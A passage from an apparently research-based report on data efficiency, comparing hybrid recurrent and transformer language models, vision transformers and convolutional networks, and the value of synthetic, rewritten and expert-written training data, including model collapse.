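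Siems and colleagues found the same result with a different design. They extended Kimi Delta Attention so that a single layer can represent rotations as well as swaps, which made the model much better at synthetic tracking problems. After training on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, the extended model averaged 54.06% on nine language benchmarks, while the unmodified model averaged 54.09%.

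Some evidence does fit the theory. Hybrids built with Mamba-2, a recurrent layer that shares the transformer's theoretical limits, did worse than the transformer at the largest size, with 0.698 bits per byte against 0.682. But Mamba-2 differs from Gated DeltaNet in more than expressivity, since it cannot selectively erase one entry. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that something other than expressivity, such as steadier training, may explain the gain. Sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates became increasingly frequent in Olmo 3 but stayed rare in the hybrid. They also note that Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues might still be more expressive than a transformer in ways that nobody has yet proved.

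### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026) later examined which predictions accounted for the hybrid's gain. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, they gave both 7-billion-parameter models the same passages and compared their losses on every token. The hybrid's loss was lower by an average of 0.038 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "of" and "the". A loss lower by 0.04 means the hybrid gave the right token a probability about 4% higher in relative terms.

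The hybrid's lead almost disappeared when the next token completed a long phrase that had already appeared word for word. It was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in prose, code and markup. In both cases the answer is already in the text and attention can retrieve it. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) describes the recurrent memory as lossy but well suited to tracking things that change.

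Li and Merrill then wrote artificial passages to separate these abilities. The hybrid was better at recalling which person held a role or which object had a property, while the transformer was better at closing an open bracket at every distance from 32 to 1,024 tokens. All three tasks depend on earlier text, so distance alone cannot explain the difference.

This study compares the same two models, so the difference in their training data affects it too. A better corpus would also help most with content words, which depend on knowledge, and hardly at all with copying. Three smaller models provide a cleaner test because they each have a billion parameters and were trained on the same data mix. The hybrid's largest lead over the transformer was about 0.06 on all tokens and 0.12 on selected content words that did not continue a repeated phrase. The purely recurrent model also beat the transformer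 on those words, but on repeated five-token phrases it was 0.10 to 0.20 worse than either model with attention. The architecture therefore accounts for at least part of the pattern. Li and Merrill speculate that the recurrent layers keep track of people and events in a document.

### Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

If the hybrid gains on some kinds of prediction and not on others, a single data multiplier cannot hold for every benchmark. The multiplier also depends on the shape of the learning curve, because a small lead corresponds to many tokens when a score rises slowly with more training. On some tests the hybrid had no lead when pre-training ended.

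| Test group | Olmo 3, after pre-training | Hybrid, after pre-training | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

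On code and general question answering, the final multiplier before mid-training was below 1. The weak result on code fits poorly with the theory, whose main examples are about running programs. After mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text, the hybrid was ahead in all five groups. However, Merrill and colleagues used the larger Olmo 3 model's mid-training recipe, which merges two separate runs, so this stage does not isolate the effect of architecture either.

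After post-training, the hybrid fell behind Olmo 3 more clearly on some benchmarks. Once trained on long worked solutions, it scored 80.5% on MMLU against Olmo 3's 74.9%, but 66.2% against 69.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. In the last stage, the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers and replied without a long written solution. The hybrid then scored 10.1% on the AIME, against 23.5% for Olmo 3. It also trailed Olmo 3 by 12 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but kept its lead on MMLU.

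In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, guesses that the recipe suited the older model better. Much of the recipe is text from stronger models, and a different architecture may need text from different models. Numerical errors may also have contributed, because small rounding differences can build up as the state passes from token to token. The settings that prevented this slowed generation so much that, at release, reinforcement learning took more compute with the hybrid than with Olmo 3. Later software fixes recovered much of the speed, but these problems show that a saving in pre-training tokens need not carry over to the finished model.

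### Other recurrent designs

Kimi Linear, a Chinese hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, is the best-known model that uses Kimi Delta Attention. It outscored Olmo Hybrid on mathematics and science after training on a similar number of tokens, but the two models differ in size and training data, so their scores don't show which one is more data-efficient.

The experiments by Siems and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. Their hybrid with ordinary Kimi Delta Attention, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, averaged 53.9% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for a transformer that another group had trained with the same recipe. That group's hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention averaged only 52.7%, so implementation details accounted for 1.2 points of the apparent 3-point advantage over the transformer. Siems and colleagues also compared scaling curves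 on a second corpus, where the recurrent and hybrid models had a lower loss than the transformer at every scale. They report these gains as differences in loss and do not convert them into equivalent numbers of training tokens.

According to Siems and colleagues, the scaling study of xLSTM, another recurrent design, found that transformers overtook it as the number of tokens per parameter rose. They saw no such crossing with their own models, though the lead of the small ones narrowed slightly. Looping helps most when a model has plenty of text for its size, so the xLSTM result shows the opposite pattern. A recurrent design that does best with few tokens per parameter would suit a developer short of text. But that developer would also repeat the text and use much stronger weight decay, and none of these comparisons tests a hybrid under those conditions.

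## Evidence from vision models

Since 2020, vision researchers have many times compared transformers with convolutional networks, an older design, on scarce data. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images that transformers must learn from examples. In early comparisons, these assumptions greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but most of that advantage disappeared when researchers trained the transformers with better settings. With billions of images, the two designs perform about equally well.

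### The supply of images

The 2022 version of Epoch AI's forecast covered images as well as text. Villalobos and colleagues combined an outside estimate of the world's stock of photos with their own count of pictures on large platforms. In that count, each second of usable YouTube video was one image. They also divided the number of photos shared on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat by 5 to 15, because people share the same picture several times. The combined estimate was about 4.4 trillion images, growing by 8% a year. (The printed range of 8.1 to 23 trillion does not contain this central figure, so its lower end is presumably a misprint for 0.81 trillion.)

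The largest image dataset identified in "Will we run out of data?" held 3 billion images. The paper projects that training sets would match the stock of available images around 2046 if past growth continued, or around 2039 if dataset growth followed compute. These dates look early given the paper's own figures. Even at 31% a year, the top of its range for dataset growth, a dataset of 3 billion images would not match the stock until about 2060.

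Datasets have since grown much faster than that. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion images with accompanying text from public web pages, ten times as many as the largest previously reported set. That is still about 2% of the estimated stock. Much of the stock is private, such as pictures sent through messaging applications, but developers also don't use all the public images they have.

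*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta vision model with 6.7 billion parameters. Meta started with 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.7 billion of them. The main training phase took a million steps of 4,096 images each, or 4.1 billion images. Meta could have trained four times as long on the original pool without repeating an image.

### Which abilities still improve with more images

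Wang and colleagues trained models to match each image with its text. They used datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion unique pairs but trained every model on 100 billion pairs in total, repeating the smallest set 100 times and the middle one ten times. The table gives error rates in percent for their largest model.

| Test | 1 billion pairs, 100 epochs | 10 billion pairs, 10 epochs | 100 billion pairs, 1 epoch |
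|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photo (ImageNet) | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Finding the caption for a photo (COCO) | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Telling where a household photo comes from (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Telling which country an object photo comes from (GeoDE) | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |

On standard tests such as the first two, going from 10 to 100 billion unique pairs made no statistically significant difference. This is roughly what we would expect from the experiments on repeated text. According to the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to text, ten epochs over 10 billion pairs are worth 78 billion unique pairs, while 100 epochs over 1 billion are worth only 16 billion.

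Scores on tests of where a photo was taken kept improving, as did image search in languages rare on the web. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the dataset, so a model sees about 3.6 million different Telugu examples in 10 billion pairs and 36 million in 100 billion. Repeating the first 3.6 million can strengthen what a model learns from them, but the model still never sees a festival or type of house that appears only in the rest. Developers can get some of the same benefit by changing the training mixture. When Wang and colleagues raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the mixture, results in those languages improved considerably and results in common languages fell slightly.

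By contrast, filtering the data to keep only the 5 billion English pairs whose text best matched the image improved results on standard tests but made the models worse on images from other cultures. So whether 100 billion images are more than enough depends on what the model will be used for.

DINOv3 shows how much the choice of images can matter when their number is fixed. Siméoni and colleagues grouped similar images into clusters and sampled evenly from them, so that the most common subjects on Instagram would not dominate. In shorter runs of 200,000 steps, this raised accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% with the raw pool to 81.3%. Adding images that resembled established research datasets, along with some of those datasets, raised it to 87.0%. Part of this second gain may come from training on images close to those in the tests. Each run used about 0.8 billion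 images, fewer than the raw pool or the selection contained, so the gains came from a better mixture rather than more images.

Longer training also exposed a problem that more images could not solve. DINOv3 is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images without labels or captions. It learns to give different crops of a picture similar descriptions and to fill in the descriptions of hidden patches. Its accuracy at naming objects rose throughout training, but its ability to mark which pixels belong to which object peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. This ability declined because the descriptions of individual patches had become too similar to that of the whole image.

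Siméoni and colleagues repaired this by adding a term to the loss:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S describes one patch in the current model, and each row of X_G describes the same patch in an earlier copy of it. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches. The new term therefore keeps these similarities close to the earlier copy's while letting the descriptions change. Performance on the pixel-level tasks began to recover within 10,000 steps, so the limit had been the training objective rather than a lack of images.

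### What a convolution assumes

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a network that makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Convolutions build in the assumptions that useful patterns in images are local and that they look the same wherever they appear.

To detect vertical edges, a network can use a small convolution, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a three-by-three square by a weight and adds the results. With weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, the sum is large wherever a dark area meets a lighter one to its right. The network applies the same nine weights at every position, or about 50,000 times in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Shifting the picture therefore shifts the output by the same amount, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere.

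A vision transformer cuts the same image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like the tokens of a sentence. It processes every patch with the same weights, so it shares part of the convolution's second assumption. But attention can connect any two patches from the first layer, and the network starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours. It has to learn this by adjusting a list of numbers for each position.

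With enough images, a vision model can learn the two-dimensional layout of an image from data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer and found that, after training on a large dataset, the model had similar position embeddings for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. Giving the model row and column coordinates did not improve on numbering the patches in a single sequence. In a test with five labelled examples per category, the model scored 64.0% with coordinates, 64.2% with sequence numbers, and 61.4% with no position information.

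### How transformers caught up

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on three collections of labelled photos: ImageNet, with 1.3 million images; a larger version of ImageNet, with 14 million; and Google's private JFT collection, with 303 million. The transformers trained on the smallest collection scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. The best transformer trained on JFT reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same images.

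"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" trained models on random subsets of the JFT image dataset to find how much data a transformer needs to outperform a convolutional network. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more. The paper added no regularisation for the smaller subsets, in order to compare the designs themselves, but this choice favoured the design that overfits less, as it did in comparisons of masked diffusion and autoregressive models.

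Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues retrained the same transformer on ImageNet alone with a different recipe they called DeiT (*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020).

| Network and recipe | Labelled training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 86 million parameters, original recipe | 1.3 million | 77.9% |
| Same transformer, DeiT recipe | 1.3 million | 83.1% |
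| Same transformer, DeiT recipe with a convolutional teacher | 1.3 million | 84.5% |
| Convolutional network, 66 million parameters | 1.3 million | 84.3% |
| Transformer, 86 million parameters, original recipe | 14 million | 84.0% |
| Transformer, 86 million parameters, original recipe | 303 million | 84.2% |

The DeiT recipe improved accuracy by 5.2 points without any change to the network. This is more than four fifths of what the original recipe gained from 230 times as many images. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the original results for 1.3 million and 14 million images gives a data multiplier of about 8. This estimate is rough because the larger ImageNet also has more detailed labels, but it exceeds most of the measured multipliers for new language architectures.

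Most of the improvement depended on augmentation, which alters the training images but leaves their content recognisable. The recipe shifts colours, distorts and partly erases images, blends pairs of images and their labels (Mixup), and pastes a rectangle from one image into another (CutMix). Without Mixup and CutMix, accuracy fell to 76.7%, below the original result. The recipe also used a sixth of the original weight decay, because the stronger setting interfered with training. Augmentation did the most to reduce overfitting on images, whereas strong weight decay was the best remedy on repeated text.

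The convolutional teacher provides more direct evidence that the built-in assumptions are useful. Touvron and colleagues trained transformers to match another network's answers as well as the correct labels. A transformer reached 82.7% accuracy when its teacher was a convolutional network with 81.7% accuracy, but only 81.9% when its teacher was a transformer with 81.8%. The students of convolutional teachers also made decisions more like those of convolutional networks. Touvron and colleagues think the student picks up some of the teacher's inductive bias from its answers, though they consider this hard to prove.

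With this much augmentation, convolutional networks outperformed transformers only slightly, even on tiny datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a convolutional network scored 98.0% and the transformer 97.5%, after up to 7,200 epochs. A transformer trained with a convolutional network as its teacher scored 98.5%.

Self-supervised training also helped models learn more from the same images. In an early experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues hid half of the patches in each image and trained a transformer to predict their average colours before training it on labels. This raised ImageNet accuracy by two points, to 79.9%. They used JFT for the first stage but saw similar gains with ImageNet alone, so most of the benefit came from the objective rather than the additional images.

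Convolutional networks improved too. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional design that combines many earlier improvements and competes well with the vision transformers of its time. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then tested whether transformers still had an advantage with billions of images. Their largest convolutional network, trained for eight passes over about 4 billion labelled images, reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Another team's transformer, trained with slightly more compute, had reached 90.2%.

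The comparison is not fully matched. Smith and colleagues took the transformer's score from the published report, and that model had trained on an earlier version of the dataset with about 3 billion images. Their convolutional network was also optimised for the chips they used. Still, the difference is far smaller than the one Dosovitskiy and colleagues found, where transformers matched the accuracy of convolutional networks with two to four times less compute. Smith and colleagues point out that many such studies compared transformers with the original ResNet, a convolutional design from 2015. The lead of transformers at large scale was therefore partly due to a weak baseline, as was the lead of convolutional networks at small scale.

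### Building in an exact symmetry

A convolution's assumptions are only approximately true of photographs, since the sky is usually at the top. Some physical problems have exact symmetries. If one rotates a scene of colliding blocks, together with the direction of gravity, the outcome rotates in the same way. A network f is equivariant to such a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every input x. It then never has to learn from examples that a rotated collision is the same collision.

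*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Both models predict the motion of three to ten simulated objects from two earlier moments. Each token represents one face of an object's surface. One set of experiments fixes training compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varies the number of unique tokens from 2 million to 200 billion.

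The equivariant network did better than the standard transformer at every dataset size, and by a much wider margin when data was scarce. But the transformer matched it on small datasets, provided it trained for thousands of epochs on scenes that were randomly rotated and shifted in each epoch. This augmentation gave the transformer the same information, though it needed more passes. In a single epoch over plentiful data, augmentation made no difference, since every scene was already new.

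With unlimited data and limited compute, the equivariant network still had about half the loss of the standard transformer at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. According to the fitted curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times the compute to halve its loss. However, these comparisons use idealised operation counts. Training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant network's software was less efficient, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice.

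In their scaling law, the data exponent β was 0.73 for the equivariant network and 0.38 for the standard one. The size exponent was lower for the equivariant network, at 0.35 compared with 0.91, so with the best split between size and data, both networks improved at about the same rate as compute grew. Benefiting from the higher data exponent would require very large equivariant models, whose loss the fitted formula underestimates.

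Studies of molecules also suggest that building in an exact symmetry can improve a scaling exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. Equivariant networks had better exponents than unconstrained ones, and those with richer geometric representations had the best, so the advantage of equivariance grew with compute. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), an equivariant model of small molecules improved faster with more data than the same model trained with augmentation, but the augmented model was sometimes more accurate when data was scarce. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that built-in assumptions matter most with little data. It also differs from what Brehmer and colleagues found for colliding objects, where augmentation caught up with equivariance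 but did not surpass it.

### Video from children's head cameras

Children learn to see without labels and from far fewer scenes than DINOv3 used. Researchers have begun to train models on video from small cameras worn on children's heads. The BabyView collection has about 868 hours of this video from children aged 6 to 36 months, and the older SAYCam collection has 472 hours from three children. If one second of video counts as one image, BabyView holds about 3 million images, or one for every 540 selected to train DINOv3.

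*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) tests a version of V-JEPA trained on BabyView for about 1,500 hours of viewing, or less than two epochs. V-JEPA is a self-supervised model that predicts an abstract description of the hidden parts of a video instead of their exact pixels. The test comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object passing through a wall. Similarly, a model that has learned how objects behave should make larger prediction errors at the moment something impossible happens.

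The study compares this model with one of similar size trained on SAYCam, and with models trained on about 2 million and 22 million videos. The first comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of more child-view video. The others can't give a data multiplier, because the models differ in size and the videos differ in content as well as number. Two other projects from 2026 study the same kind of learning. *EgoBabyVLM* is a benchmark for models that learn to connect different kinds of input from everyday first-person video, and *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* argues that zero-shot world models are data-efficient.

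These collections are small compared with what a child sees. BabyView's 868 hours equal about 72 days at 12 waking hours a day, whereas a two-year-old has been awake for nearly 9,000 hours. A model that performs worse than a two-year-old after training on BabyView has therefore also received about a tenth as much visual input. It had no control over where the camera pointed, while a child chooses what to look at and can pick things up.

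### How far this carries over to language

In vision and physics, an assumption built into the architecture saves the most data when it is true of the problem and the model could not easily learn it from the training examples. Data augmentation can often supply the same information if the developer has enough compute to train for many more epochs. With enough varied data, an approximate assumption, such as the one built into convolutions, matters little, while an exact symmetry may still help.

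Fewer assumptions of this kind hold for language. A language transformer already applies the same weights to every token, so it doesn't have to learn a word's meaning separately for each place in a document. Language has no other symmetry as exact as rotation. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, but swapping the nouns in "the dog bit the man" changes the meaning. Text is harder to augment for the same reason, though replacing random tokens and reversing passages lowered the loss on small datasets.

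The lesson about baselines applies more directly to language models. An architecture with a useful built-in assumption, such as a hybrid's running memory, should have its largest lead when text is scarce and the transformer it is compared with is poorly regularised. DeiT's improvement from 77.9% to 83.1% shows how much of such a lead a better training recipe can remove. The results with 100 billion images suggest a limit on how much data any recipe or architecture can save. Ten passes over a tenth of the data were enough for common objects but not for rare ones, and a language model whose training data lacks text about a small town or a little-used language would have the same problem.

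## Tests of whether generated data can replace human data

If models could write good training data, developers could produce as much text as they could afford. The stock of human writing would no longer limit them, and a more data-efficient architecture would matter much less. This possibility is the main objection to the claim that data is running short, and developers already include synthetic text in many training sets. In controlled tests, adding generated text has usually worked better than only repeating human text. But the gains are small for the amount of text generated, and they depend on where the generating model got its knowledge.

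### Rewriting documents

In the simplest method, a developer has a language model rewrite documents as encyclopedia articles, tutorials or lists of questions and answers, then trains a new model on both the originals and the rewrites. For example, a sentence about the military origin of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, becomes a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer. Training on ten versions of a sentence pushes a model to learn the fact instead of the wording, much as training on altered photos helped vision transformers.

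Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) compares rewriting training text with repeating it. The team trained an early version of Kimi K2 further on encyclopedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8%, ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. The single rewrite accounted for about 70% of the gain, so a clearer form or knowledge added by the rewriting model may have mattered more than variety. The team rewrote its other large collections at most twice, and it lists factual errors among the unsolved problems.

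Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested how much rewriting helps when human text is very scarce. As in their ensemble experiments, they trained well-regularised 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 8B, a much stronger model, rewrote each document up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, a data multiplier of 1.48, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. The rewrites contained about 3.7 billion tokens but helped only as much as about 96 million extra human tokens would have, so replacing one human token took nearly 40 generated tokens.

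Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the multiplier to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. All three methods also lowered by at least 0.12 the loss that large ensembles approach, so at least part of their benefit is separate from that of ensembling.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports larger gains. They trained the rewriting model to write clearly, stay faithful to the source and focus on what the new model had not yet learned. With 400 million tokens of human text, the new model averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks. A model trained only on repeated human text scored 47.3% with 1.2 billion tokens, so the data multiplier on these tests is above 3.

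On HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, the same model did slightly worse than one that repeated 800 million tokens, so the multiplier there is below 2. Yu and Xiong used a collection of question-like tasks to decide which rewrites were useful, and this may have favoured benchmarks that resemble those tasks. They also trained each model until it stopped improving, and the models with rewrites trained for longer.

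The share of the rewriting model's question-and-answer texts that had a relevant question and a correct answer rose from 35% before the extra training to 96% afterwards. Removing the reward for faithfulness cut the advantage over repetition by more than half.

### New documents from related ones

Rewriting preserves the content of one document, but a corpus also contains information in the relations between documents, such as a scientific paper and the program that implements it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, use these relations in three steps:

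1. They search the corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. They take a model already trained on the corpus and train it further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. They give this model documents from the corpus, collect the new documents it writes, and train a fresh model on both.

From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines. Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a hidden concept c that two related documents d₁ and d₂ share:

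P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

To predict the second document, the model has to infer the concept from the first and write something new about it. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it doesn't train this skill directly.

The method uses no outside model to write text, so any gain has to come from the corpus. Yang and colleagues compared it with repeating the corpus 20 times and with an "oracle" trained on far more unique text. All the models had 3 billion parameters and trained on the same total number of tokens.

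| | 10 billion unique tokens, 200 billion in training | 50 billion unique tokens, 1 trillion in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with repetition | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from generated documents | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain of the oracle | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Share of the oracle's gain in accuracy | 42% | 48% |
| Share of the oracle's gain in loss on web text | 50% | About 16% |

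According to the 2023 formula for repeated text, doubling the unique text from 10 to 20 billion tokens would have closed about half the gap to the oracle. The generated documents therefore had a data multiplier of roughly 2 in the smaller experiment.

The larger experiment is less encouraging. Training on generated documents still achieved a similar share of the oracle's gain in accuracy, but the differences in accuracy were small, and its share of the oracle's reduction in loss fell to about a sixth. The oracle was also weaker than intended because Yang and colleagues had only 482 billion unique tokens for it, less than ten times the 50 billion available to the other models. They did not retune the training settings for 20 repetitions in either experiment, and stronger weight decay might have improved the baseline. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to generate the documents.

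More training data made the generated documents more accurate. The share with factual errors fell from 15.1% in the smaller experiment to 8.7% in the larger one, but it was only 1.8% for real documents.

### How much generated text a mixture can bear

In the largest study of mixtures of generated and web text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Mixtures with about 30% rewritten text worked best. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text. Training only on textbook-style pages, which a model wrote from keywords instead of source documents, gave a notably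 higher loss.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times depends on the baseline, which was unfiltered web text. Rewriting both cleaned and varied that text, so a quality filter might have provided part of the benefit. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting helped less when they started from a higher-quality filtered corpus.

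Roberts and colleagues also included the cost of rewriting. If w is the share of rewritten tokens and N_r the size of the rewriting model, total compute is

C = 6ND + 4N_r·wD

The second term covers reading the originals and writing the new versions. When the rewriting model is the same size as the new model, a rewritten token takes 10N operations, compared with 6N for a human-written one. A much smaller rewriting model adds little computation. When human text was plentiful and the rewriting model was small, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²².

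| Experiment | Unique human text | Best share of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | About 75% to 90% |
| Roberts and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model | 5 billion tokens | 13% with compute for 3 epochs, 71% with compute for 24 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 billion tokens | 37.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 billion tokens | 12.5% |
| Kang and colleagues | Plentiful | About 30% |
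| Roberts and colleagues, 22-billion-parameter model | Plentiful | 32% |

The best share of generated data is highest where human text is scarce and compute is abundant, because each generated document then replaces another repetition of a human one, which adds little by that point. The best share also depends on model size. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that with a trillion training tokens, it was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion.

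Researchers disagree about whether rewriting still helps very large models. Qin and colleagues estimated how much new human text an unlimited number of paraphrases could replace. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that paraphrasing is equivalent to adding at most about 70% more human text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 3% for one with 7 billion. They trained no model above 600 million parameters, so the 3% figure is an extrapolation.

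The 22-billion-parameter model trained by Roberts and colleagues is evidence against that projection. When 32% of its training text was rewritten, its average error over 16 text sources was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on human text. A third of this improvement came from programming languages, which the rewriting model had been trained on and the human corpus covered poorly. On the web corpus C4, the two models differed by only 0.001. Rewrites had replaced almost a third of the human text, so the loss on C4 should have risen more if they were worthless.

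### Model collapse

A developer who trains each new model on the previous one's output risks model collapse, in which rare material disappears over many generations and each model's errors add to those of the next. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Rare material can disappear even when a model has learned its frequency perfectly. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain village. If a developer draws 1,000 documents from such a model, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the village. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents cannot learn that the village exists.

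A simple case shows why it matters whether the developer keeps the human data. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n observations, and the next generation's data come from that estimate. If σ² is the variance of one observation and new data replace the old each time, the variance of the estimate after G generations is

G · σ²/n

which grows without limit. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data, including the human data, the newest batch makes up only 1/G of the total. Its random error then shifts the estimate by only 1/G as much, and the variance is

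(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²) · σ²/n

The sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), the constant in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) makes the same reply for language models, reporting that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing synthetic data with real data still does harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that much of this disagreement is about definitions. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with an equally large set of purely real data, while the replies examine whether errors grow without limit. A developer who has used up the human text cannot add more of it, so the useful comparison is between adding synthetic data and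 repeating the human text.

Keeping the human data limits the damage, but it doesn't make the generated data useful. In the example of the average, the human data alone still gives the best estimate, and every later batch adds noise. Evidence of a benefit has to come from experiments on real text, which so far mostly cover a single generation. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten documents, but they did see the predicted pattern with textbook-style pages.

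### Answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning can produce training material that is better than the model's average output. A developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, has the model attempt each one many times, and uses the program to score the attempts. The developer can then keep the correct attempts as training text, which is called rejection sampling, or adjust the parameters directly to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The cycle repeats with the improved model and harder problems. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) presents reinforcement learning as a way for models to expand their training data beyond the limited supply of text.

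The new information comes from checking the model's solutions, and each check supplies little of it. If a model solves a problem half the time, learning whether one attempt succeeded provides one bit. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each check provides an average of 0.08 bits, and getting one correct solution takes about a hundred attempts. The method therefore uses a lot of compute and depends on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

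Generated data works best where checking answers is easy and reliable. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof. In laboratory science, an experiment can check a prediction, but it takes time and money. The Kimi K2 paper gives a research report as an example of work that usually can't be verified this way. For such tasks, the developers had the model grade its own answers against written criteria, and they used tasks with verifiable answers to keep improving its grading. However, skill at judging mathematics may not carry over to judging essays, and a model that shares the writer's misconceptions will approve the resulting mistakes.

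### Paying experts for new data

Developers also pay experts to write example solutions and criteria for grading answers. Other suppliers build training environments, such as a copy of an office program with a set of tasks and a way to check whether the model completed them.

Companies spend heavily on this data. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, announced in October 2025 that it was paying those experts more than $1.5 million a day. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

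These sums buy little text. At $100 an hour, $1.5 million a day pays for 15,000 hours of work. If every hour produced 1,000 words, a year's output would be about 7 billion tokens, or 0.02% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. Spending on environments yields more training data because a model can attempt each one any number of times. Kimi K2's developers reduced the human work further by generating simulated tools and tasks.

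It is less clear how far the resulting skills transfer. Patel pointed to the hundreds of paid experts per skill, which suggest that training in one field helps little in the next, but this evidence is indirect. Developers might buy data for every profession because customers want fewer mistakes in each, and the data costs little compared with computing. A direct test would be to train a model in the environments of one profession and measure how much less data it needed for another.

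### New information or easier learning

A general argument against generated data comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that a model trained only on a certain corpus cannot write text containing more information about the world than the corpus does, apart from whatever its designers built in. For example, if a village's population appears nowhere in the corpus, rewriting the corpus will not reveal it.

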